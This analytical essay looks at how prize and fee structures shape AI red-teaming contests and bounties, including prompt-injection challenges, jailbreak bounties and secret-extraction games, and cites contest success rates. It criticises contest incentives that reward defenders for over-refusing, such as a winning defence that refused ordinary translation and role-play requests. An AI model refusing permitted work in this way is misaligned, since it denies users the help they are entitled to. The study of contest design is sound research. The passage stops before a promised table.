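The full contest seems never to have run. The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. A defence by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100 per cent against all three in December 2019, according to the leaderboard kept by Brown and colleagues. In April 2020 the organisers were checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page in an index of open-source software. The code was last changed in September 2020.

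A perfect score in the warm-up was weaker evidence than it looked, because Brown and colleagues had shown that a defender could stop two of the three attacks just by adding random noise to each picture and hiding how confident the program was. Neither trick would make the program better at telling birds from bicycles. This is why Brown and colleagues wanted live attackers, but without the full contest nobody learned whether a 90-day prize would have attracted good defences.

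### A share of the attackers' fees

Several later platforms, all built on cryptocurrency, pay defenders when attacks fail. In Teeception, from the blockchain company Nethermind, a defender writes instructions for an AI agent and puts up a bounty, which an attacker wins by breaking the agent. In the description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Teeception*, the developers promise defenders 20 per cent of attempt fees while the agent remains unbroken, and the whole bounty if it lasts until a timeout. They don't explain where the other 80 per cent of the fees goes.

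InjectMe, a 2026 hackathon project, has a tournament mode that puts 80 per cent of each attempt fee into the prize pool and gives 10 per cent each to the defender and the platform. If nobody breaks the agent, the defender also keeps the pool. In its bounty mode, the defender funds the prize and attempts are free.

On a third platform, Sui Sentinel, defenders earn tokens for every failed attack. The platform's *AI Agent Security Through Economic Incentives* (2025) calls this "Perfect Economic Alignment" because defenders earn more by building stronger agents. It doesn't give the defender's share of the fee.

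None of these descriptions includes figures on players or payments, so the platforms' claims about incentives can be judged only by the arithmetic. Sui Sentinel published its description shortly before a launch planned for late June 2025. Teeception's developers last changed their code that month, and Ecosyste.ms lists its website and browser extension as unfinished. The project had 27 GitHub stars, which work roughly like bookmarks.

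### When a stake pays for itself

Let φ be the fee for an attempt, s the defender's share of it, B the stake and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. When an attempt fails, the defender earns sφ, and when one succeeds, the defender loses B. Putting up the stake pays on average only if

(1 − p) × sφ > pB,

which means that p must be below sφ/(sφ + B). With Teeception's 20 per cent share, a $10 fee and a $1,000 stake, this is 2/1,002, or about 0.2 per cent. An attacker needs a chance above φ/B, which is 1 per cent.

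| Chance of success per attempt | Attacker's average gain per attempt | Defender's average gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$9.00 | +$1.00 |
| 0.2% | −$8.00 | about $0 |
| 0.5% | −$5.00 | −$3.01 |
| 1% | $0 | −$8.02 |
| 2% | +$10.00 | −$18.04 |

If an attempt has between a 0.2 and 1 per cent chance of success, both sides lose money on average. They can't both gain at any chance of success, because every dollar the attacker wins comes from the defender and about $8 of each $10 fee goes to neither of them. Two people who care only about money will both take part only if the attacker thinks an attempt has more than a 1 per cent chance and the defender thinks it has less than 0.2 per cent.

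Giving the defender the whole fee would nearly close the gap, with the defender breaking even at 0.99 per cent. The attacker and defender would still be betting against each other, which may make for a good test, but most people would not call it perfect alignment.

At the defender's break-even point, attackers pay about $5,000 in fees for each $1,000 prize. Freysa's players paid only slightly more than the prize, though their payments also added to it. A defender who expects to make a living this way is relying on attackers to keep paying far more in fees than they can expect to win.

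The defender may have another reason to take part, though, such as testing the agent. If the true chance of success is 0.5 per cent, a break takes 200 attempts on average. The defender earns $398 from the 199 failures and loses $1,000 on the break, so learning of the weakness costs $602. An ordinary bounty of $1,000 with free attempts would cost $398 more but probably attract many more attackers.

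This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that the contest continues until a break, and that fees don't increase the stake. Changing the second assumption makes less difference than one might expect. If the contest stops after n attempts and the defender recovers the stake, the average gain is

[1 − (1 − p)^n] × [sφ(1 − p)/p − B].

The part in the first brackets, the chance of a break before the timeout, is always positive. The timeout therefore changes the size of the gain or loss, but the defender still breaks even at 0.2 per cent.

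A timeout helps the defender if attackers improve with practice. If attackers have no chance of a break in their first 20 messages, a defender who can withdraw after those 20 collects the fees for them at no risk. A platform that wants a real test should therefore set a minimum number of attempts as well as a time limit.

Adding the fees to the prize, as InjectMe's tournament mode does, changes the result much more. Suppose the fee is $10, the starting stake is $1,000 and the contest stops after 500 attempts. If the agent resists every attempt, the defender recovers the stake and gains $4,500 in fees. The defender can now break even when each attempt has a higher chance of success, about 0.37 per cent. At that rate, the agent has an 84 per cent chance of being broken before the contest ends, but the fees the defender keeps in the other 16 per cent of cases are enough to offset the losses.

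The growing pool also lets both the defender and late attackers profit from the same contest. If each attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of success, the defender expects to gain from the start, and attackers expect to gain once about 292 attempts have failed. Both gains come from the fees that earlier attackers paid.

### Why defenders refuse too much

All of these schemes reward a defender whose system isn't broken, and the simplest way to earn that reward is to build a system that does nothing useful. A chatbot that answers every message with an apology will never reveal a secret or help with a crime. Unless the defender loses money for false refusals, which are harmless requests that the system wrongly rejects, the defender always gains by refusing more.

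Sui Sentinel says competition between attackers and defenders will produce the best security practices, but nobody in that competition wants to use the agent for ordinary work. In a game where the agent should never release its money, the defender loses nothing by making it treat everyone as a possible attacker. A payment assistant that did the same would be secure, but customers wouldn't use it.

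The 2018 proposal guards against this with an entry test. A defence could answer "bird", "bicycle" or decline to answer, and to be eligible it had to label 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Brown and colleagues set no limit on how many other pictures a defence could decline, because the contest was about avoiding confident mistakes. The best strategy might then be to decline anything that looks unlike the ordinary pictures. That is reasonable if a person can handle the declined pictures, but much less so if the program is steering a car.

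*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game with a simpler test. Players protect an imaginary bank account by choosing a secret access code and writing instructions for a language model. The model must reply "access granted" when it receives the code, and attackers try to get that reply without permission. Players can't save a defence that never grants access.

Some players got around the intent of the rule by writing a defence that blocked almost everything, then choosing an access code strong enough to overcome it. Toyer and colleagues noticed that long access codes were often attacks themselves, and removed them when turning the game's data into a benchmark. The benchmark measures how often a model resists known attacks and how often it accepts the right code.

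The table gives the benchmark's results for five models from 2023, on attacks that try to get access without the code. The last column is the product of the other two and is not part of the benchmark.

| Model | Attacks resisted | Correct codes accepted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 66.1% | 19.1% | 13% |
| Claude 2.0 | 53.1% | 52.7% | 28% |
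| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 50.1% | 45.4% | 23% |
| Code Llama, 34 billion parameters | 41.1% | 63.7% | 26% |

If a contest paid only for resisting attacks, the smaller Llama 2 would come second. But it rejected more than four in five correct codes, and it comes last if accepting correct codes counts equally. GPT-4 did best at both, so the two aims don't always conflict. Still, a defender without access to a better model can raise its security score by refusing more.

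### What a usefulness test can miss

The organisers of a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, put more work into their entry test. Teams tried to stop a chatbot from revealing a six-character secret, then attacked one another's chatbots. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* that 39 teams submitted 72 defences, and that the organisers accepted 44 after checking whether the defended chatbots were still useful.

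The organisers asked each chatbot questions from two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Defenders could practise on similar questions, but not on the final set. The organisers also talked to the chatbots, and reserved the right to disqualify any that gave very short answers, stopped answering after a certain number of messages or replied in an unnatural format. They set the pass marks leniently, expecting any defence that did not affect normal conversations to pass.

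Even so, one of the three winning defences told the chatbot to refuse translations, role play and games, which are ordinary requests. The same team converted its Llama 2 chatbot's answers to lower case because this made the secret harder to recover. A test made up of exam questions is unlikely to detect either change, and defenders aren't penalised for a loss of usefulness that the organisers don't measure.

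A pass mark also gives defenders no reason to exceed it. Suppose a chatbot must answer 80 per cent of harmless questions. A team whose chatbot answers 95 per cent can make it refuse another 15 per cent of them without losing any money, and has reason to do so if this stops even one attack.

The organisers ranked defences by how many teams had broken them. Each defence started with a value of 1 and lost 15 per cent of its current value every time another team extracted the secret, so one that ten teams had broken was worth 0.85^10, or about 0.20. The defence with the highest value won. Attackers eventually broke all 44 accepted defences, so nobody would have won a prize for surviving. The ranking still rewarded the best work, and sponsors who doubt that any defence will hold should pay defenders this way. But a ranking always produces a winner, so winning is not in itself evidence that a defence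 is secure.

### Putting a price on false refusals

A sponsor can pay for usefulness directly instead of setting a pass mark. In the made-up example below, the defender chooses between a permissive system and a strict one. The defender earns $2 for each failed attack and loses $1,000 for each successful one. The sponsor also sends one harmless request for every attack.

| | Permissive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
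| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 30% |
| Average gain per attack, if only attacks count | −$3.01 | +$1.00 |
| Average gain with $14 for each harmless request answered | +$10.85 | +$10.80 |

The defender chooses the strict system unless the sponsor pays about $14 for each harmless request the system answers. Whether the sponsor should pay that much depends on how much harm refusals do where the system is used. Someone who can't get a recipe loses very little, but a hospital whose assistant rejects 30 per cent of legitimate questions will stop using it. The harmless requests must also resemble attacks in style and subject, or the defender can be strict only with messages that look suspicious and still collect nearly all the money.

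Amazon used a scoring rule of this kind in 2025. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between ten university teams. Five teams each built an automated attacker, and the other five each made a coding assistant from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Each attacker held 200 scored conversations with each assistant, so a tournament had 5,000. An assistant lost a conversation if it produced insecure code or helped with a cyberattack.

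The judging made refusal especially attractive. To save the human judges from reading every piece of code, Amazon told them to look at the attacker's intent. If the attacker made a malicious request and the assistant answered with any code, harmful or not, the attacker won. An assistant that answered a doubtful request with a harmless alternative could therefore lose a point it would have kept by refusing.

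Amazon balanced this by testing each assistant on ordinary work in every tournament, using questions the teams had not seen. Sahai and colleagues say the organisers scaled a defender's score down "aggressively" if its assistant had become less useful than the original model. Even simply multiplying safety by usefulness would have a strong effect. An assistant that stops 99 per cent of attacks but keeps only 60 per cent of its usefulness would score 59, while one that manages 90 per cent on both would score 81. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the teams that stood out had balanced safety with usability.

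UC Santa Barbara reports that the team PurpCorn-PLAN won $250,000. The Czech Technical University in Prague reports that its team, AlquistCoder, won $100,000 for second place among the defenders. Every team also received $250,000 in sponsorship, whether or not it won a prize. This suits students, who could not have risked that much of their own money on a contest.

Amazon offered the same amounts for the following year. With ten teams, sponsorship comes to $2.5 million and prizes to $700,000, so 78 per cent of the money doesn't depend on results. The teams also avoid the losing bets of the cryptocurrency platforms, because Amazon pays both sides and ranks defenders only against other defenders.

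Amazon's first set of rules penalised an assistant for becoming less useful, but may have given teams little reason to make it more useful. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* (2025) changed this for the 2026 contest by ranking developers on improvements in both usefulness and security. The assistants had to add features and fixes to whole web applications. The attacking teams also had to simulate ordinary users, and part of their score depended on how well the resulting applications worked, so false refusals became a problem for both sides.

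### Hiding the rules from attackers

Defenders can also survive longer by hiding their agent's instructions. Some attempts will then fail only because the attacker guessed the instructions wrong. This protection can disappear as soon as somebody leaks them, so a defender who relies on it may collect fees for security that won't last.

InjectMe keeps the agent's instructions hidden and runs the agent in sealed hardware, which is supposed to stop either side from interfering. Brown and colleagues instead required defenders to publish their complete program in readable code. Attackers could then design pictures for a particular defence, so its survival would have been much stronger evidence that it worked.

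Publishing everything may be impractical for a commercial product, but attackers can learn a lot by experimenting. At SaTML, attackers could hold unlimited practice conversations with each chatbot before making their scored attempts, which targeted a different secret. The most successful teams figured out how the defences worked, including which secrets were decoys. Amazon added 200 unscored conversations per match-up after its attacking teams asked for them. Free practice makes hidden rules less useful, so defenders have less reason to rely on them.

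### Losing part of the stake

On Teeception and InjectMe, an attacker who breaks an agent takes the whole prize. The defender learns about the weakness but has no prize money left to test a repair. In Tensor Trust, a break costs the defender only part of its balance, and the account stays in the game.

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers 415,644 attacks between players of the game, of which 7.9 per cent succeeded. A successful attacker takes 10 per cent of the defender's balance if the defence includes instructions after the attacker's text, and 5 per cent otherwise. The account then locks for up to an hour. At the average success rate, a defender who loses 10 per cent to each successful attack would need to earn about 0.86 per cent of the balance from each failed one to break even, or $8.60 on a balance of $1,000. The game pays defenders a small amount for each failed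 attack, and players can also make up their losses by attacking others.

When players whose defences had been broken returned within a week, they made a working change in 78 per cent of cases. The success rate of attacks similar to the one that had broken them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. Chen and colleagues could not assign repairs at random, and players who return are probably more committed, so the changes may not explain the whole drop. The players were also competing for imaginary money. Still, the results support letting defenders continue after a break if the sponsor wants better defences.

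A sponsor with real money could go further and return part of the lost stake if the repaired system resists both the original attack and new variations on it. This check has to include the usefulness test, because the quickest repair is often to refuse everything that resembles the attack, and a defender who wants its stake back will be tempted to do that.

Tensor Trust shows players the full text of every attack against them, so a defender who is beaten also gains a working attack. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against somebody else within a week 10 per cent of the time. The figure was 0.03 per cent for comparable attacks that were circulating in the game but had not reached the player. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether a description of the technique would be as useful to defenders as the full text. A description could be enough where the same people attack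 and defend, but an engineer responsible for a real product usually needs the working attack to check a repair.

### When the developer is the defender

Most AI companies that pay for attacks are testing their own systems. Unlike a Teeception defender, they earn no fees when attacks fail, and they pay when attacks succeed. They also lose customers if their products refuse too much, whereas contest defenders have no such reason to avoid false refusals. The companies' incentive is weaker for a specialised safeguard, such as one against dangerous biology questions, because few customers will notice it. The incentive disappears if the company tests a stricter version than the one it sells.

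A company can reduce what it pays without making its product any safer, by narrowing the bounty's scope or setting stricter criteria for a successful attack. Suppose a jailbreak has an 80 per cent chance of working on each test question, independently of the others. The chance that it works on all five questions, as OpenAI's biology bounty requires for the full reward, is 33 per cent. With ten questions, as in Anthropic's test of its classifiers, the chance would fall to 11 per cent. The same jailbreak would still work on eight of the ten on average, which could be enough to do harm.

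Strict criteria also have a legitimate purpose. A company that paid for every odd reply would spend its budget on trivial findings, and a jailbreak that works on every question is more dangerous than one that works on a few. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company chose its criteria for these reasons or to avoid paying. Saving the prize money is probably less tempting than being able to announce that nobody won, since $50,000 matters little to a company of OpenAI's size.

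One solution is to have someone other than the defender write the rules. In the spring 2025 contest on AI agents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for attacks on their own models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the researchers who ran the contest wrote 44 scenarios, each with detailed criteria for success, and applied them to 22 models from eight companies. Attackers did not know which model they were facing. A company could not easily narrow the scope to suit its own product when its competitors' models faced the same scenarios.

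A company running its own bounty could instead hand the full prize budget to an independent organiser at the start, and agree that any unspent money will go towards the next round. The company would then save nothing by rejecting a report. The organiser should also decide which reports count and publish the number of partial successes, including those that won no money.

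## Should the money go to the first break, the best attackers or everyone who succeeds?

An organiser with a fixed prize budget can give it all to the first person who breaks the system, award ranked prizes to the people with the most breaks, or divide it among all the breaks. OpenAI gives the full reward in its biology bounty to the first person who succeeds.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo compete for $9,000 in a month-long contest to break a set of AI agents. At their usual pace, Ana finds 30 breaks a month, Ben 15 and Cleo 5, at random times. The table shows their average winnings if all three work until the contest ends.

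| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 for the first break | $5,400 | $2,700 | $900 | 1 |
| $9,000 for the most breaks | About $8,900 | About $100 | $0 | 50 |
| $9,000 shared in proportion to breaks | $5,400 | $2,700 | $900 | 50 |

The first-break prize and the shared purse pay each person the same on average, because each person's chance of finding the first break equals their share of all the breaks. Cleo may still prefer the purse, since a fairly dependable $900 is easier to plan around than a 10 per cent chance of $9,000. But the first-break contest would end after about 14 hours on average, and nobody would have a reason to look for a second break. For the sponsor, that is a poor use of $9,000 unless the system is so hard to break that a single success is valuable.

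If the money goes to whoever finds the most breaks, Ana wins about 99 per cent of the time. Ben and Cleo would do better not to enter, and if they don't, Ana needs only one break to win. Prizes for lower places would keep Ben and Cleo in the contest. In a larger contest with 40 paid places, someone in 45th place has good reason to keep looking for breaks until the deadline, but someone in 300th place has almost none.

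With a shared purse, people keep attacking after their first success until another break is no longer worth their time. Ana's 30 breaks earn $180 each, but a 31st would add only about $71 to her total because it would reduce the value of the first 30. A sixth break would add about $159 to Cleo's total. The leader therefore has the least incentive to continue, although this hardly matters when there are hundreds of entrants and nobody has a large share.

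A bigger weakness is that every break earns the same, however hard it was to find. If people can find plenty of breaks for $5 worth of time each, they will keep submitting them until a $15,000 pool is split among about 3,000 breaks, at about $5 each. Nobody who cares only about money will then spend ten hours on a difficult one.

### One large prize or several

In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) worked out how to divide a fixed sum of prize money to get the most total effort. In their model, contestants differ in ability and know only their own. Whoever puts in the most effort wins first prize, the next wins second, and so on. If each additional hour of effort is no harder than the last, the sponsor should put all the money into first prize. If each additional hour is harder than the last, several prizes may be better.

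Suppose the sponsor has $10,000. With a single prize, an attacker who might finish first or second is competing for the full $10,000. If the sponsor splits the money into $7,000 and $3,000, the difference between first and second falls to $4,000, but an attacker who might finish second or third is now competing for $3,000 instead of nothing. If each extra hour of work is as burdensome as the last, the split loses more effort from the ablest attackers than it gains from the others. If each extra hour is more burdensome than the last, a larger prize would draw little more effort from the ablest attackers, so the split loses little of their effort.

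People who attack AI systems in their spare time are probably in the second situation, since giving up a tenth free evening is harder than giving up the first. An automated attacker is closer to the first situation, because its thousandth attempt uses about as much computing as its first. Automation therefore strengthens the case for one large prize. But Moldovanu and Sela assume that the sponsor wants only to maximize total effort, and a red-teaming sponsor also wants a variety of ideas.

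Prizes along the way can also help when contestants are unequal. Sela and Tsahi's *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions* models two players competing to win two matches out of three. Dividing the prize money between matches doesn't change total effort if the players are equally able, but if they aren't, a scheme that also pays for early matches gets more effort than a single final prize. With only a final prize, a weaker player who loses the first match has little chance of winning and may give up, which lets the stronger player relax. Red-teaming contests have many players and no knockout, but weekly prizes should help similarly by giving people who had a bad first week something to compete for in the second.

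### More rivals, less effort, better results

In models of research contests, a small field tends to work best, but real contests often let anyone enter. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) used data from TopCoder, a programming contest platform, to test the effect of additional rivals.

TopCoder divided several hundred entrants into "rooms" of up to 20, and the people in each room competed with one another on the same three problems for 75 minutes. Some rooms had fewer people because entrants didn't turn up or didn't divide evenly, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem. They had 9,661 observations on 645 problems, nearly all from rooms of 15 to 20 people. The table gives the change in score with each additional competitor. The average score was about 283 points.

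| Type of problem | Change in average score | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems from one field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems that combine several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

More rivals made the typical contestant do worse, but each one also added a chance of an exceptional solution. The loss of effort outweighed that extra chance on problems with a standard method, while the two roughly cancelled out on problems where nobody knew which approach would work. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that free entry suits only highly uncertain problems. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but judging by the standard errors, the 2.2-point gain in the best result on uncertain problems could easily be zero. It is safer to conclude only that additional rivals do not harm the best result on those problems.

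A safeguard that nobody has broken resembles an uncertain problem, so a sponsor that wants a first break should let many people try. Running familiar attacks against a new model is more like a standard problem. The comparison is loose, because programmers with 75 minutes can vary only how hard they concentrate, while attackers in a month-long contest can give up entirely. Scores also fell with added rivals in contests that had no cash prizes, so money was not the only cause.

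An organiser might get both benefits by copying TopCoder's rooms. It could randomly assign red-teamers to groups of 20, each with its own prizes, and have all the groups attack the same systems. Each person would have only 19 rivals, but the sponsor would still receive the best attacks from all the groups. The organiser would have to stop people from joining more than one group.

The best contestants may not need this protection. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, followed 2,775 programmers through 755 contests. Most did worse against more rivals, but the most skilled did better. In the 2011 study, high scores fell more than low ones. However, that study ranked people by their score on the problem instead of their past record, and low scores had less room to fall since scores couldn't go below zero.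 If the 2015 result carries over to red teaming, a sponsor that depends on a few excellent attackers loses little by letting everyone else in.

### How Gray Swan divided $171,800

Gray Swan combined all three rules in its spring 2025 challenge on AI agents. Attackers had to make agents perform forbidden "behaviours", such as showing one patient another patient's medical records. Gray Swan released new behaviours in four weekly waves and divided the money as follows.

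| Prize | Total | Who could win it |
|---|---|---|
| Most breaks | $86,000 | The top 40 in each of waves 1 and 2, the top 60 in wave 3 and the top 100 overall |
| Shared purses | $45,000 | Everyone with a break that counted, in proportion to their number of breaks |
| First to break everything | $25,800 | The first person to break all of a wave's behaviours on a given model, $300 each time |
| False refusals | $10,000 | The 20 people who submitted the most, $500 each |
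| Newcomers | $5,000 | The first 50 new users to achieve a break, $100 each |

A person's break counted only once for each combination of model and behaviour, so the highest possible score in a wave with nine behaviours and 21 models was 189. This kept people from repeating an easy break all week for points, so anyone who wanted a high rank eventually had to attack the harder combinations.

Attackers had good reason to leave the harder breaks until last, because all breaks counted equally. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attackers succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions with indirect prompt injection, but in only 5.7 per cent when they talked to the agent directly. At those rates, an indirect attack takes about four sessions to succeed and a direct one about 18.

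Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and achieved more than 62,000 breaks. The organisers paid less than $3 in prizes per break. Gray Swan's rules gave the example of a $15,000 purse split among 3,000 breaks, which would pay $5 each. With so many breaks, the actual payment was probably much lower. The rules counted only the first 15,000 breaks, and if that limit applied separately to each of the three purses, a purse that reached it paid $1 per break.

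People also had to earn at least $100 across all the prizes before Gray Swan would pay them. At $1 a break, someone who won nothing else needed 100 breaks to reach the minimum, while the average participant made about 31 breaks. Many people who broke an agent therefore received no money from this contest, even though the purse was open to everyone. Amounts below $100 carried over to later contests, which gave these people a reason to return.

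The $300 prizes for breaking every behaviour on a model rewarded completeness, since someone who was first to break eight of the nine got nothing for it. The prize was the same for every model, although some were much harder to break than others, so attackers seeking it would naturally start with the weakest models, where the sponsor had least to learn. A larger prize for the models that had resisted best in earlier waves would have spread the effort more usefully.

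Gray Swan settled ties by speed. This matters most among the leaders, because several may have broken everything there was to break. The rule gets findings to the sponsor early, but it favours people who can start as soon as a wave opens. Most waves opened at 1 p.m. Saturday on the US east coast, which was 4 a.m. Sunday in Melbourne, home of the best attacker on Gray Swan's original site.

Counting breaks by person also gives people a reason to open a second account, since they could submit the same breaks again and be paid twice. Ranked prizes have a similar problem. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, applied one contest's published prize schedule to the results from one of its tracks, where people competed to speed up a program. A winner who entered under two names could have taken both first and second prize, earning $9,600 instead of $6,000. Gray Swan allowed one registration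 per person. A single prize for the first break doesn't need this rule, because a second account can't win it again.

### Paying for the shortest attack

Small scoring rules can change the attacks people submit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest with a $200 prize for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, which anyone could "steal" by finding a shorter one. The two highest scorers overall won $8,000 and $3,500. HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, also gave higher scores to shorter prompts.

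With an ordinary first-break prize, a challenge ends once somebody succeeds, but a stealable prize gives everyone, including the current holder, a reason to keep attacking. The sponsor gets a series of attacks on the same target, and the later ones may be more useful to engineers because they contain fewer irrelevant words.

But attackers will spend some of that time trimming a prompt that already works instead of looking for another weakness. Criminals don't care how long a prompt is, so a collection of attacks from such a contest will contain too few long ones. A model trained only on this collection might remain vulnerable to attacks that need several paragraphs to set up.

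The rule also rewards attackers for holding back their best prompts. Suppose the record is 50 words and an attacker has a prompt of 30. Submitting it now would show rivals that a prompt that short can work. The attacker could instead pad it to 49 words, take the lead, and save the short version for the last hour.

If the organiser publishes the winning prompts, someone can also copy the shortest, delete one word and take the whole $200. Zanolini and Le study this problem in contests where every improvement becomes public, and they favour paying for each improvement according to how much it adds, at prices the sponsor fixes in advance. For example, the sponsor could pay $2 for every word below 100. The first person to submit a 60-word prompt would earn $80, and a copier who removed one more word would earn $2. Anyone who held back a shorter prompt would risk someone else claiming the money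 for it first. The sponsor would pay at most $200 per challenge, and possibly much less.

### A few people find most of the breaks

After the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan ran a three-week contest on indirect prompt injection with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

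Breaks on every model rose roughly in line with attempts, so people did not seem to be running out of ways to succeed. One reason is that they could reuse what worked. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups that differed by only a few words. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote one of the next three groups listed.

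Gray Swan's earlier challenge had the same feature. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a single template that worked on 33 to 58 per cent of the behaviours tested on each of five models. The contest counted each combination of model and behaviour as a new break, so the ban on repeats didn't apply. Someone paid by the number of breaks has good reason to try a successful template on every model and behaviour before looking for another. That suits a sponsor that wants to know how widely an attack works, but one that wants a list of weaknesses may pay for the same weakness 63 times.

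Skill was also very uneven in a ten-day contest that HackerOne held in September 2025 with Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. Of the 124 who solved ten or more, 73 solved the final and hardest challenge. Of the other 93, only one solved it and 47 never tried. There were 1,772 solutions in total. If the organisers had divided a purse equally among those solutions, 12 per cent of the money would have gone to the introductory challenge and 4 per cent to the final one.

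A separate purse for each target would correct this without requiring anyone to judge difficulty in advance. In Gray Swan's $40,000 contest, attackers broke Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,670 times in about 19,600 attempts (8.5 per cent), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about 60 times in about 12,000 (0.5 per cent). If each model had had its own $3,000 purse, a Gemini break would have earned about $1.80 and a Claude break about $50. Attackers would have moved towards Claude, which would have brought the two payouts closer together. The organiser would need a rule for a purse that nobody wins, such as adding it to the same model's purse in the next round.

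### A larger prize for fewer attackers

Gray Swan relaunched its contest site on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, about 75 per cent more than in spring 2025. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the money. The contest is again about indirect prompt injection, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attackers in the first contest, in 2024, broke the weakest chatbots within minutes and usually broke even the strongest within about a day. To attack an agent, people now have to set up a test environment and plant text or images where the agent will come across them, which he says explains the shortage of capable attackers.

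His account is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the one number he gives. The 15,000 people in Gray Swan's community are those who take part in its online chat. That number has not fallen, and many of them may never have been able to break a leading model. Gray Swan also sells the services of skilled attackers, so it benefits if AI companies believe such attackers are scarce.

If skilled attackers really are becoming scarce, large prizes for the best will bring results now but won't train their successors, because newcomers earn almost nothing while they are learning. The 2025 challenge set aside 3 per cent of its money for newcomers. The $100 prize just met the minimum payout, so a new user could be paid for a single break.

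The relaunched site gives them other rewards, including training certificates and a route into paid work of the kind Gray Swan does for AI companies. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Two weeks of new scenarios would be too short for that, however large the prizes, but the site's beginner challenges stay open between major contests, so people have time to become good enough to compete for the money.

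## Can payment buy variety instead of repetition?

Attackers paid per break tend to reuse a method that works, as they did in Gray Swan's contests. A sponsor that wants a list of weaknesses can therefore end up paying for the same one many times. To avoid this, the sponsor can refuse to pay for duplicates or pay more for findings that differ from earlier ones.

### Who pays for duplicates

Bug bounties usually pay only the first person to find a flaw. This saves the sponsor money immediately, but people who are often beaten to the reward will want higher pay for the reports that do earn money.

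Let c be the cost of finding a weakness and d the chance that someone else has already reported it. A finder who is paid only for new reports needs a reward of at least c/(1 − d) to break even. The table uses an assumed c of $500 for the time each finding takes.

| Chance that a finding is a duplicate | Break-even reward for a new finding |
|---|---|
| 0% | $500 |
| 50% | $1,000 |
| 80% | $2,500 |
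| 90% | $5,000 |

If the sponsor pays $1,000 for an original finding and nothing for a duplicate, and 80 per cent of findings are duplicates, a finder earns an average of $200 per finding for $500 worth of time. People who notice this will leave, so in the long run the sponsor has to pay more for originals to cover the time spent on duplicates.

A cheaper option is to make duplicates less likely by keeping a public list that describes, in general terms, what people have already found. If the list reduced the share of duplicates from 80 to 50 per cent, the break-even reward would fall from $2,500 to $1,000. It wouldn't prevent duplicates when people work on the same weakness at the same time. The sponsor could split the reward among them, which would leave the average payment unchanged but make each person's payment more predictable.

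The sponsor also has to decide when two findings are the same. In ordinary software, two reports are duplicates if one fix resolves both. A weakness in a trained model may have no ready fix, so judges often have to compare the attacks instead. But two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same fault.

### Paying by a novelty score

A program can make the comparison instead. In their 2024 policy brief, Rehse and colleagues proposed that pay rise with both harm and novelty. They then registered their hypotheses and methods and tested the idea in two experiments, in April and July 2025. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), an unfinished draft, gives the early results. The finished account is a chapter the three co-wrote in Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026).

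The researchers used Prolific, an online panel, to recruit 521 Americans for the April experiment and 554 for the July one. Each participant held three conversations with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small, older language model, and tried to get it to produce harassing text. The researchers chose this model because its weak safeguards would allow enough successes to compare. OpenAI's moderation software scored each reply from 0 (not harassing) to 1 (very harassing).

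To measure novelty, another program turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A reply's novelty score, from 0 to 1, was the distance between its embedding and the nearest embedding of any earlier reply in the same experimental group. If the earlier replies were all about politics, a reply about sport would score highly. The program ignored earlier replies from the current conversation, so people could refine an attack without lowering their score.

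The control group earned bonuses for harassment alone. The novelty group earned bonuses for harassment multiplied by novelty, and saw both scores after every reply. Only the highest-earning reply in each conversation counted towards the bonus.

A reply that scored 0.8 for harassment and 0.4 for novelty would earn 80 per cent of the full bonus in the control group but only 32 per cent in the novelty group. Lower pay might have made people try less hard, so in July the researchers changed the novelty scale to run from 1 to 2. The same reply would then earn 112 per cent of the bonus in the novelty group (0.8 × 1.4).

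The table gives the average scores, with novelty on the original scale in both experiments. The last row averages each person's own results, so it differs from the product of the two rows above it.

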